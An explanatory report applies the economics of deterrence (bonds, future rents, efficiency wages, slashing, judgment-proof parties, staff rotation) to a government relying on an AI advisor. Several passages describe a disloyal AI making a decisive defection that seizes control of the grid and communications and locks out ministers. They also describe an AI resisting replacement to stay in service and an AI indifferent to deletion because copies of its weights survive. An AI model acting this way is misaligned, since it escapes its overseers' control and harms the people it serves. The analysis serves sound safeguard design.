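# Why reputation-based safeguards fail against a one-shot catastrophic defection

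## The safeguards and the condition under which they deter

Reputation-based safeguards keep an advisor honest by giving it something to lose, such as money on deposit, a well-paid position or a good name that brings in future work. The advisor forfeits some or all of this if its client catches it cheating. Economists have had a formal account of such threats since the late 1960s, when they began to analyze crime and law enforcement in terms of costs and benefits. In this account, a threat deters an advisor only while the expected loss is bigger than the gain from betrayal. The safeguards can therefore fail, because a single betrayal can be worth more than everything the advisor has.

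In this report, the principal is the person or body that receives the advice and bears its consequences. The advisor is the person or AI system whose recommendations the principal relies on, whether or not the advisor has formal power to act. Defection, or betrayal, is the advisor's deliberate use of the principal's trust against the principal. Honest mistakes do not count, however harmful. A disloyal advisor is one whose aims conflict with the principal's and who will defect when doing so serves those aims.

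### A government that can check advice only afterwards

Suppose a government relies on one advisor for recommendations on procurement, public debt and the security of its power grid. The advisor might be an official with thirty years in the ministry or an AI system that reads every file in it. The ministers cannot tell good advice from bad by looking at it, since they would hardly need the advisor if they could. They sign the contract, or hand the grid's control software to the recommended supplier, and learn from the results months or years later whether the advice was good.

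The AI version of this case gained a real counterpart in September 2026, when the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialized AI advisors. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet and recommend what to do. The recommendations draw on approved inputs and sources, which restricts what the advisors read but not what they recommend. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with AI support, "within a governed framework". The National (2026) reported that the advisor will present final recommendations on each subject and connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions. Ministers still decide, but a minister who receives a finished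 recommendation with precedents for every item on a long agenda may have little basis for challenging it.

Other governments are more hesitant, or at least less consistent. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press (Hosford, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, 2026). Britain has moved the other way. Its minister for AI ordered changes to guidance that urged officials to limit their use of AI (Koopman, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, 2026). In November, Downing Street confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of a prime minister's speech, but said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

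In business, people with more authority seem to defer to AI more. In a survey of 5,002 workers described in Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026), a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of employees. Peck's *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026) reports the same two-to-one gap and links it to "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. The survey covered only people who already use AI, so the share among all managers is probably lower. However, only 10 percent of enterprises let AI agents execute decisions without human approval, according to a survey of 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries covered in Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026).

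Usually, the AI makes a recommendation and a person signs off on it. The protection this gives depends on whether the person would ever refuse, and a manager who trusts the AI's judgment over their own has no obvious reason to refuse.

### Bonds, rotation and reputation

A government can sue a cement supplier that delivers the wrong grade or tonnage, or delivers late, but it cannot write an equally enforceable contract for advice. The closest it could come is a clause such as "recommend whatever is best for us, given what you know". To enforce that, a court would have to establish what the advisor knew at the time and what would have happened under a different recommendation. Paying by results does not solve the problem, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and a betrayal may look like good advice for years. Institutions therefore tend to leave the content of the advice open and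 try to shape the advisor's incentives.

One safeguard is a bond, something of value that the advisor forfeits if the principal catches it defecting. Money in escrow is the plainest example. A pension that the ministry can cancel for misconduct works in much the same way, as does a license that took years to earn.

Rotation means replacing the advisor on a schedule, regardless of performance. An official who will leave in three years has less time to make the ministry dependent and knows that a successor will soon read the files. The equivalent for an AI advisor would be switching to another developer's system at fixed dates. A drawback of rotation is that an advisor with three years left has less future income to lose than one with thirty.

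Reputation works through that future income. An advisor with a good name can expect more and better-paid work, but loses that prospect if a client exposes them. *Corporate Heroin*, by Henderson and Spindler, describes the same restraint on employees. Someone who cheats one firm will normally find it impossible to get a job at another. But an employee who has saved enough to retire no longer cares about the next job, so the threat of losing it no longer deters them. Henderson and Spindler argue that firms know this and hold down their employees' savings for that reason, which would explain some of the perks and conspicuous spending in corporate life.

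These safeguards deter an advisor only if it has something it would mind losing, and this condition matters more for AI than for people. The company that supplies an AI system can post a bond and has a reputation to protect. But if the system's aims differ from the company's, the company's losses deter the system only to the extent that it cares about the company. The rest of the example covers the case most favorable to deterrence, in which the advisor, human or AI, values what it could lose.

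### The deterrence condition

One inequality covers all of these safeguards. It rests on the economist Gary Becker's approach to ordinary crime in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). Becker set aside theories of criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and their basic motives need not differ.

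Call the gain from defecting G, measured in the same units as the advisor's losses. Call the total forfeit L. It includes everything a punished advisor loses:

- the bond, B;
- the future rents, V, which are the present value of what the advisor would earn by keeping its position and good name;
- any legal or other sanction.

Finally, let q be the punishment probability, the chance that the principal both detects the defection and punishes it.

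An advisor that stays honest keeps what it has, which is worth L. An advisor that defects takes G immediately. After that, with probability q, it loses L. With probability 1 − q it gets away with the betrayal and keeps L as well. The expected value of defecting is therefore

G + (1 − q) × L.

Honesty is the better choice when L is larger than this sum. Subtracting (1 − q) × L from both sides leaves

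**G < q × L.**

The threat deters defection only if the gain is smaller than the expected loss.

In a numerical example, the government's advisor earns 1 unit per period from its position. Its discount factor, the value it puts on a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now, is 0.95. Next period's unit is therefore worth 0.95 today, the following one 0.9025, and so on. If the advisor expects to stay indefinitely, its future earnings are worth 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19 units today.

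| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Future rents | V | 19 |
| Bond | B | 11 |
| Total forfeit (no other sanction) | L = B + V | 30 |
| Punishment probability | q | 0.8 |
| Expected loss from defecting | q × L | 24 |

Suppose a contractor offers the advisor a payment worth 5 to steer a tender its way. This is well below the expected loss of 24, so an advisor that compares the two will decline. Now suppose the advisor has an opportunity worth 1,000, such as a chance to divert a large part of the state's reserves. The expected loss is still 24, because the advisor's salary and bond have not changed. To deter this defection, the government would need a total forfeit above 1,250, since 0.8 × 1,250 = 1,000. Future rents supply 19 of that, so the bond would have to supply more than 1,231, which is about 112 times the present bond and equal to 1,231 periods of the advisor's pay.

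Better detection hardly helps here. Even if the government caught and punished every defection, the expected loss would rise only from 24 to 30. A probability cannot go above 1, so once detection is good, any large increase in deterrence has to come from a larger forfeit.

Below that ceiling, a larger forfeit can substitute for a higher chance of punishment. A forfeit of 240 with a one-in-ten chance of punishment gives the same expected loss of 24. Becker pointed out that this combination is cheaper for the state, because catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a heavier fine costs next to nothing. The equivalence holds exactly only for someone who is indifferent to risk. A person who likes risk responds more to a change in the odds of conviction, and a person who dislikes it responds more to a change in the penalty. Becker took the evidence on serious crime in the United States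 to mean that offenders, on balance, like risk. We have no particular reason to expect an AI system to share that preference, and the running example treats the advisor as risk-neutral.

Becker's essay dealt with burglars and tax evaders. A few years later, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, turned to the people who are supposed to catch them, whose position is much closer to the trusted advisor's. Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching slides, gives the algebra. An official earns more on the job than he would elsewhere. If he takes a bribe, the state catches and dismisses him with probability q, and he drops to the outside wage. If he isn't caught, he keeps both the job and the bribe. He is just willing to stay honest when the wage premium equals the bribe times (1 − q) ÷ q. The premium must therefore be a quarter of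 the bribe when q is 0.8, and 24 times the bribe when q is 0.04.

Such premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. The official pays an entry fee and earns it back through the higher wage, provided he keeps the post. The fee therefore works as a bond. In theory, the state could then cut its audits almost to nothing and rely on enormous fees, but Olken notes that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause.

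This version differs from the condition above because Becker and Stigler's official loses the bribe when caught, while the advisor in the running example keeps G whatever happens. If the government could always recover the gain from an advisor it caught, the existing forfeit would deter any gain up to 120 instead of 24. It would still not deter a gain of 1,000, which would take a bond of more than 231. Recovery is realistic for money in a domestic bank account, but much less so for a secret the advisor has already sold or for control over a system the government no longer runs. Anyone deciding how far to trust an advisor with such secrets or systems should therefore use the stricter condition, in which the advisor keeps G.

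### What officials do under threat of loss

The condition is of little use unless real officials act on such calculations. The evidence Olken collects suggests that they do, though less neatly than the algebra implies.

In 1996 the city of Buenos Aires began a crackdown on corruption in hospital purchasing. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared what hospitals paid for identical supplies before and after. Prices fell by 14.6 percent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, then rose to 9.7 percent below the starting level. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers got detectably lower prices only in the later phase, when monitoring was milder. This is roughly what one would expect if q and L multiply, since a good salary deters nobody when no one is checking, and very heavy monitoring deters even badly paid officers.

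Olken's own experiment, on village road projects in Indonesia, is more sobering about q. He told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4 percent. His team then dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost. The audit threat cut the missing share of reported spending from about 28 percent to about 19 percent, a real improvement that still left a lot of money missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming.

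The auditors do not seem to have been bribed, since their scores broadly matched those of independent engineers, but they had trouble proving theft. They found faults in 90 percent of villages, mostly ones such as missing receipts and skipped tendering procedures, which do not amount to evidence of theft. Villages under audit also hired more relatives of local officials, a practice the auditors did not examine.

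An advisor is harder to convict than a road builder, because honest advisors are often wrong. The running example's value of 0.8 for q is therefore generous. If the government notices nine out of ten bad outcomes but can show deliberate betrayal in only a third of those, q is 0.3 and the expected loss in the example drops from 24 to 9.

Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied an Indian public employment program in which officials stole from two kinds of project. When theft from one kind became more lucrative, officials stole less from the other, apparently to avoid losing a job that now offered better opportunities. So the prospect of future rents does restrain people, even when those rents are dishonest. An official may behave well today because he expects to steal more later. The economist Joel Sobel built a model of credibility on a similar idea.

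### Large defections and decisive ones

Stealing 1,000 from the treasury is a large defection, but it leaves courts, police and ministers in place, with every reason to pursue the thief. Deterrence fails in that case because the penalty is too small relative to the prize, and a large enough penalty would in principle restore it.

A decisive defection is a single defection that cannot be undone and that, if it succeeds, leaves nobody able to punish the advisor. For example, the advisor might persuade the ministers to route the army's communications and the power grid through systems that it secretly controls, and then lock them out. The gain from a decisive defection can be large or small. Even if it were worth only 20 to the advisor, which is less than 24, the ministers could not rely on their bond and salary to deter it. The 0.8 in their calculation assumes that someone can still punish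 the advisor, and nobody could if the defection succeeded.

Everything so far has been about deterrence, which changes what the advisor wants to do. A structural limit instead restricts what the advisor can bring about, whatever it wants or fears. Becker touches on this distinction when he compares fines with prison. Both make crime less attractive, but prison also reduces the number of offenses because people cannot commit them while locked up. That second effect does not depend on the prisoner's discount factor or taste for risk.

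For the government, a structural limit might be a ceiling on the money that any one recommendation can move, or a second approval from somebody the advisor did not choose. Such limits slow decisions and waste some good advice, but they can also restore deterrence. If no single recommendation can bring the advisor more than 20 or disable the courts or the police, the present bond and salary are enough to deter an advisor that values them. An advisor that fears nothing will still defect, but it will gain at most 20 instead of 1,000.

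## How large a bond must be, and where bonds run out

The deterrence condition also gives the size of bond that a position needs. If the total forfeit consists of the bond and the future rents, G < q × (B + V) becomes

**B > G ÷ q − V.**

G should be the largest gain the position offers, because an advisor can turn down ninety-nine small opportunities and then take a large one. Smaller gains can also add up, because a client can confiscate a bond only once. An advisor that has decided to betray the client may as well take everything within reach before the next audit, so ten diversions worth 20 each require the same bond as one worth 200.

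The table applies the formula to the government's advisor, whose future rents are worth 19. It uses two punishment probabilities, the original 0.8 and the lower 0.3, which represents a government that notices most bad outcomes but can rarely prove intent.

| Largest gain available (G) | Bond needed if q = 0.8 | Bond needed if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 20 | 6 | 48 |
| 100 | 106 | 314 |
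| 1,000 | 1,231 | 3,314 |

The government cannot observe G, so it has to estimate G from what the advisor's position allows, such as how much money one recommendation can move or which systems the advisor can reach.

### Deposits and pensions

A cash deposit costs an honest advisor little, since the money comes back with interest. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, identify two problems with such deposits for ordinary employees. Workers may not have the money, and, more fundamentally, an employer that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to make false accusations, which outsiders usually cannot tell from true ones. Olken noted a similar problem with entry fees.

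A larger bond gives the government more reason to seize it unfairly. A government that holds 1,231 units of its advisor's money could gain more by calling one failed recommendation a betrayal than it would pay the advisor in several lifetimes. An advisor who foresees this will refuse the post or insist on a neutral judge, who would face the same difficulty as a court enforcing a contract for advice.

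Pensions have the same flaw. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that pay which rises with seniority is equivalent to a level wage from which the employer withholds a deposit in the early years. The employer therefore has a reason to dismiss people just before they collect. Its reputation among recruits restrains it somewhat, but recruits often know little about past dismissals and can't tell which were fair. A pension also builds up slowly, so a new official may have full access to the ministry's files and almost nothing to forfeit.

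### Wages above the market rate

Instead of holding a worker's money as a bond, an employer can pay an efficiency wage, which is higher than the worker could earn elsewhere. A dismissed worker then loses the premium, as the official does in Becker and Stigler's model. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a worker makes either a fixed effort or none, and a shirker runs a constant risk of being caught and dismissed. The worker stays diligent if the detection rate times the difference in value between having the job and being unemployed is at least as large as the value of the effort saved. This is the deterrence condition again, with the saved effort as the gain and the job as the forfeit.

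The value of a job depends on how soon a dismissed worker can find another one. Suppose the detection rate is 0.8 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and a tenth of workers leave their jobs each year for unrelated reasons. With 5 percent unemployment, the wage in the model must exceed unemployment income by about 3.6 times the value of the effort. With 10 percent unemployment, 2.3 times is enough, because people without jobs take longer to find one. With no unemployment, no wage is high enough.

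Similarly, an advisor whom ten other governments would hire tomorrow at the same salary would lose almost nothing by being dismissed, unless the reason became known. Shapiro and Stiglitz leave out that possibility by assuming all workers are identical, so their model understates what an exposed advisor would lose.

Efficiency wages suit small, repeated temptations but are very expensive against a single large one. To deter a gain of 1,000 through pay alone, with the bond still at 11, the government would have to raise the advisor's earnings from 1 unit per period to about 65 and keep them there indefinitely. An honest advisor would eventually get its deposit back, but the government would never recover the extra wages.

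### Why a stream of rewards is a costly protection

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculates what it costs to protect a system with regular payments alone. He studies Bitcoin, a record of payments that anonymous computers maintain jointly, without a bank or court in charge. Computer scientists call this permissionless consensus because anyone may join. Participants, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner receives a reward. Anyone who controls a majority of the computing power can rewrite recent blocks and spend the same coins twice.

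Free entry keeps miners' profits near zero, because more miners join until the reward no longer exceeds the cost of computing. Miners who break even have no future rents to lose, so V is zero. The expense of assembling a majority of the computing power for a few hours is what protects the record. That expense is proportional to what honest miners spend, which equals the rewards.

In Budish's base case, the attacker does best with 59 percent of the computing power and needs about 14 blocks, or a little over two hours. The attack costs the equivalent of 20 blocks' rewards, so each block must pay at least $50 million to make a $1 billion attack unprofitable. Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes, so this comes to $2.6 trillion a year. The payments must continue for as long as anybody might attack, even though the attacker needs to succeed only once. Budish compares this to a country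 that is only as secure as its current spending on soldiers at the border.

Even this figure overstates the system's security, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks it adds. If the attacker faces no extra costs and the currency's price doesn't fall, the rewards cover everything it spends.

The cost falls by a factor of about 2,500, to roughly $1 billion a year, if the attacker also loses its equipment. The chips used to mine Bitcoin have no other use, so a collapse in its price would make them worthless. But a collapse would also ruin honest owners, and someone who had bet on a lower price would profit from causing one.

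A consultancy whose large fees only just cover its costs is like the miners, since it loses nothing when a client leaves. A consultancy's fees deter betrayal only to the extent that they exceed what its consultants could earn elsewhere.

### Stakes that software confiscates

Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, replaced mining in 2022 with a system called proof of stake. Validators lock up coins for the right to approve blocks, and each block needs signatures from two-thirds of the stake. If two conflicting blocks both reach that threshold, at least a third of the stake must have signed both. The double signatures prove who cheated, and the software destroys the cheats' coins, a penalty called slashing. An attacker therefore risks a large stock of capital, rather than a few hours' expenses as under mining, while honest validators keep their coins. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and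 Kannan, 2024) shows that bribery also becomes more expensive, because the briber has to compensate validators for the stakes they put at risk.

Slashing also removes the temptation Shapiro and Stiglitz describe, in which an employer falsely accuses a worker of shirking to keep the worker's bond. When the software destroys a forfeited stake, nobody gains by making a false accusation.

A system can punish an attacker without hurting anyone else only under demanding assumptions, which Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) examine in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. Every violation has to leave evidence that identifies at least some of the culprits. Honest participants have to receive that evidence before the attacker can withdraw its money, and then agree on a new record that excludes the attacker's coins.

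They construct a system that meets these requirements if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake, honest stakeholders are always active, and messages arrive within a known time, perhaps days or weeks during an attack. An attacker just below the two-thirds limit has exposed at least a third of the total stake by double signing, so it has less than a third left. Honest participants hold more than a third and can outvote it. Above two-thirds, the attacker can control the process that is supposed to punish it.

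Without the other assumptions, the guarantee fails against much smaller attackers. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with a third of the stake can sell everything before its victims compare the messages they received. If honest participants may go offline without warning, an attacker with half of the resources can build a rival history in secret and publish it later. Latecomers then see two equally large groups, each claiming never to have heard from the other. Any rule that punishes the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, go further and argue that slashing alone does not provide security in proportion to the stake, because the validators who should be punished also carry out the punishment. They conclude that someone outside the system has to enforce it.

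For advice, the requirement for evidence is the hardest to meet. Software can detect two contradictory signatures, and it could detect a payment to a forbidden account, which a government could sensibly penalize automatically. But software could not identify a deliberately bad recommendation any more easily than a court could.

### Nobody can forfeit more than they own

Even a perfectly enforced bond cannot exceed the advisor's wealth. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court finds it owes. Shavell (1986) analyzed the incentives of such parties in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the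 $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

Shavell's injurers cause harm through carelessness, whereas a disloyal advisor does so deliberately. To deter a deliberate betrayal, the forfeit has to outweigh the advisor's gain, which may be far smaller than the harm. Suppose a supplier offers the government's advisor 5 to recommend faulty grid software that will cause damage worth 10,000. The advisor will refuse if it expects to lose 24 by accepting. Limited wealth therefore weakens the incentive to be careful whenever the possible harm is large, but it undermines deterrence of betrayal only when the gain is large as well.

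If the advisor's entire savings, including the present bond, come to 60, it can forfeit at most 79 in total. With q at 0.8, no bond it can post will deter a defection worth more than 63. With q at 0.3, the limit is about 24. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who are not caught, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. A larger bond can compensate for a low chance of punishment, but only until the advisor runs out of money. Borrowing does not help much because, as Shapiro and Stiglitz note, a borrowed bond gives a worker who can go bankrupt no additional reason to avoid being caught.

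The principal could hire only advisors rich enough to post the full amount. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules exclude people who should take part. In an example from his earlier article, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but this is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out operators who would willingly pay the $100,000. In the 2005 model, the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, so a sensible regulator accepts some under-deterrence.

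A government that selects advisors by wealth also risks choosing the wrong ones. An official with thirty years in the ministry could never raise a bond of 1,231 periods' pay, but a foreign state that wanted its own candidate in the post might easily find the money.

### What an AI advisor can forfeit

An AI system may have no property and no desire for any. Some proposals attach stakes to AI, but the stakes may belong to someone other than the AI system. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that checks the reasoning of AI systems and slashes the stakes of dishonest participants. Those stakes belong to the auditors, so they give the audited system no reason to be honest.

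A government could open an account in the AI advisor's name and confiscate the balance after a betrayal. That would deter the system only if it wanted something the money could buy and expected to be around and able to buy it.

Continued deployment could also serve as a bond. A system that valued being in service would have something to lose by betrayal, but only the time in service it would otherwise have had. If its developer plans to replace it in six months anyway, it forfeits at most six months of use. A principal should also be wary of relying on this motive, because a system that cares enough about staying in service to be deterred by the threat of removal may also try to prevent an ordinary replacement.

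The developer could threaten to delete the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. But weights can be copied, and deleting one copy does little if another survives. The developer may also hesitate to destroy a product that cost a great deal to make, which lowers q even if the betrayal is proven. The threat also works only if the system cares whether its weights exist. A system may accept deletion if its betrayal brings about an outcome it wants in the world.

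The developer's or operator's money is by far the easiest thing to reach. If the government makes the company that supplies its AI advisor post the full 1,231, the company has a strong reason to test the model thoroughly, monitor its work and keep it away from systems it does not need. It may also train a model that is less likely to be disloyal. All of this is valuable, but if the model is indifferent to the company's finances, it still forfeits nothing itself, and its expected loss is zero even when detection is certain.

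If the model does care about the company, the deterrent effect of the company's bond depends on how much it cares. Suppose it counts each unit the company loses as a hundredth of a unit of its own. The company's bond then adds about 12 to the model's forfeit. With q at 0.8, the company would have to lose 125,000 to deter a gain of 1,000 in this way.

Shavell's discussion of liability for other people's acts supports the same conclusion. Making a parent company or an employer pay reduces risk to the degree that it has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. An employer can threaten to fire a careless driver, and the driver will usually care. An AI developer has to control its system through training, monitoring and restrictions on access. Liability gives the developer a reason to improve these, but it can't guarantee that they work.

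### Insurance and developer liability

A defender of financial penalties could reply that penalties need not be limited to what the advisor or its developer owns. The law could hold developers liable for the harm their systems cause and require them to carry insurance. Premiums would then reflect risks the developer could otherwise ignore, and insurers would have their own money at stake.

In an example from Shavell's 2005 article, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which brings the cost of the activity closer to the expected harm. If the insurer can observe precautions, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $500 in premiums, compared with only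 $100 in expected liability without insurance.

Compulsory insurance can make matters worse when insurers cannot observe precautions. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, its own $200 million would be at risk, but once insured it may skip safety inspections and staff training that the insurer cannot check. An insurer could verify that an AI advisor has no access to the payment system, or that a second person approves each contract, but it would find it much harder to verify that the advisor is loyal.

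Unlike a bond, which an advisor keeps by staying honest, an insurance premium is spent whether or not there is a betrayal, and if there is one, the insurer pays the victim. Insurance therefore improves compensation, and premiums that depend on precautions encourage the developer to take them, but neither necessarily increases the developer's loss from a betrayal, let alone the model's.

For harms larger than any company's value, the financial argument weakens further. Suppose a decisive defection would cause $50 trillion of harm, and the developer and its insurers could pay $2 trillion in total. If the chance of defection is one in a thousand each year, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the expected liability is only $2 billion. The developer and its insurers would reject a precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion a year, even though it would prevent $50 billion a year in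 expected harm. Requiring more insurance would not change this, because insurers cannot pay out more than they have. A catastrophe on that scale would probably also destroy much of the value of the shares, bonds and property they would need to sell to pay claims.

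## What rotating advisors prevents and what it does not

A government that cannot get a larger bond from its advisor can still limit how long the advisor stays. Rotation breaks up corrupt partnerships and limits the access and trust that one advisor can accumulate. It also brings in a successor who may discover what the predecessor hid, which raises the punishment probability, q. But rotation reduces future rents, so it can either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

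### Breaking up corrupt partnerships

A contractor who bribes an advisor to steer a tender cannot sue if the advisor takes the money and recommends someone else, so the bargain depends on the prospect of further deals.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) tested whether rotation would undo such bargains, after the German federal government had ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. Students in Bonn played 30 rounds as firms or officials, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled if the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose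 everything they had earned.

An official who took a bribe earned 6 more in that round by deciding honestly. Favoring the firm was profitable only if it brought in more bribes later. Some firms and officials stayed in the same pairs throughout, while others got a new random partner every round. The average bribe offered was 2.93 units in fixed pairs and 1.65 with changing partners, and the share of manipulated decisions was 43.3 percent in fixed pairs and 14.3 percent with changing partners.

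Later experiments found more consistent effects of rotation on officials than on the people bribing them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials dealing with strangers were more likely to keep the bribe without returning the favor, and German players in the role of firms responded by bribing less. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

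In his experiment, Abbink rotated staff more thoroughly than any ministry could, yet one decision in seven was still corrupt. He also points out that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although a city and a committee member have no dealings beyond that one vote. If a single deal is valuable enough, it can be worth making without any prospect of future dealings, and an advisor planning a decisive defection may not need a partner at all.

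### Access that grows with tenure

After twenty years in a ministry, an advisor knows which reports nobody reads and which colleagues approve documents without checking them, and may still have passwords from three previous posts. Such familiarity may make larger frauds possible. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of employees and managers who defrauded their own organizations. The median loss was $50,000 when the culprit had worked there for less than a year and $200,000 when they had been there for more than ten. Part of the difference is presumably due to rank, since people with long service tend to hold more senior posts.

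Organizations that used job rotation or mandatory vacations had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that used neither. The frauds against them also lasted 8 months instead of 12. ACFE does not separate rotation from vacations, and organizations with such rules probably have other good controls too. The data also include only discovered frauds, so rotation could lower the median loss without preventing any fraud, by exposing small thefts that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

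### What a successor finds

The most direct evidence on successors comes from a bank in Argentina. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) followed 100 loan officers, who recommended how much to lend to each firm and then rated its risk every month from 1 to 5. Officers had a reason to hide trouble, because a bad rating reflected on the officer who had arranged the loan. The bank's policy was to move each firm to another officer after about three years, so officers could anticipate the handover.

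Hertzberg and his coauthors compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms to separate changes in an officer's candor from changes in a firm's health. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the ratings were nearly useless, since firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. The ratings also improved for officers who ended up keeping the client, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them.

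An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. If the successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors could report bad news during their first six months without harming their own careers.

These officers were protecting themselves, and they could limit the damage by owning up. Someone who has committed fraud gains much less from confessing and may use advance notice to destroy evidence. India's central bank had required leave for bank staff in sensitive positions since 2015, but Money9's *Banks to send employees in sensitive positions on surprise leave* reports that employees involved in fraud hid the evidence before going on leave. The central bank then told banks to send these staff on leave without notice for at least ten working days a year. ThePrint connects the change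 to a fraud of about 140 billion rupees at Punjab National Bank, which some of the bank's officials had helped commit.

Compulsory leave is a brief form of rotation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) expects American banks to require at least two consecutive weeks away. Meanwhile, the bank has to block the employee's remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions and give the daily work to someone else. The rationale is that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence to stay hidden. The Société Générale trader behind a 4.9 billion euro loss took only four days off in August 2007 and postponed a year-end vacation, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Real Failure of Controls at Societe Generale* (2008).

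A stand-in can easily notice a missing payment, but bad advice is harder to recognize. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation disciplines people when management can verify the relevant information. Otherwise, management does not know whether to blame the predecessor or the successor, and people put in less effort. If a software supplier fails eight months after a handover, for example, the old advisor can say that the new one managed the contract badly, and the new one can say that the supplier was a poor choice from the start.

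Auditing also depends on judgment, and the evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. American rules require the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years but let the same firm continue. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, examined more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms and found little evidence that a new partner improved audits. They found more evidence of improvement after larger changes. A newly hired audit firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, and clients were more likely to correct past accounts after several senior members of the audit team changed together. However, companies may change auditors because something is already wrong, which could also explain these findings.

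Results from other countries are mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found that audits in China were better in the years around a change of partner. *Empirical evidence*, an analysis of Italy's rules, also found that changing partners helped, but changing firms brought no further improvement. A government should therefore be cautious about assuming that rotation will greatly increase q.

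### The cost of a shorter horizon

Rotation might have to increase q a lot just to make up for the future rents it removes. With four periods left after the current one, the advisor's future rents fall from 19 to 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574 + 0.8145, or about 3.5. In the last period there are no future rents, which leaves only the bond of 11.

| Periods left | Future rents (V) | Total forfeit (L) | Largest gain deterred if q = 0.8 | q needed to deter a gain of 9 |
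|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed end | 19 | 30 | 24 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 11.6 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 8.8 | 0.82 |

If q is already 0.8, better detection cannot make up the loss. Even certain punishment would deter gains only up to 14.5 with four periods left and 11 in the last period. A government that starts with q at 0.3 has more room to raise it, but a successor would have to double it, and eventually almost triple it, to preserve the original deterrent.

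The last row assumes that the government holds the bond until a successor has gone through the files. If it returns the money on the advisor's last day, the advisor loses nothing for any betrayal discovered later.

Italian audits offer some evidence that a short horizon matters. Companies there have to change audit firms after nine years and partners after seven, so if one partner serves the full seven years, another partner from the same firm can serve at most two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2026) found lower audit quality among clients whose partner had the shorter horizon. The paper had predicted this because such a partner has less to gain from getting to know the client.

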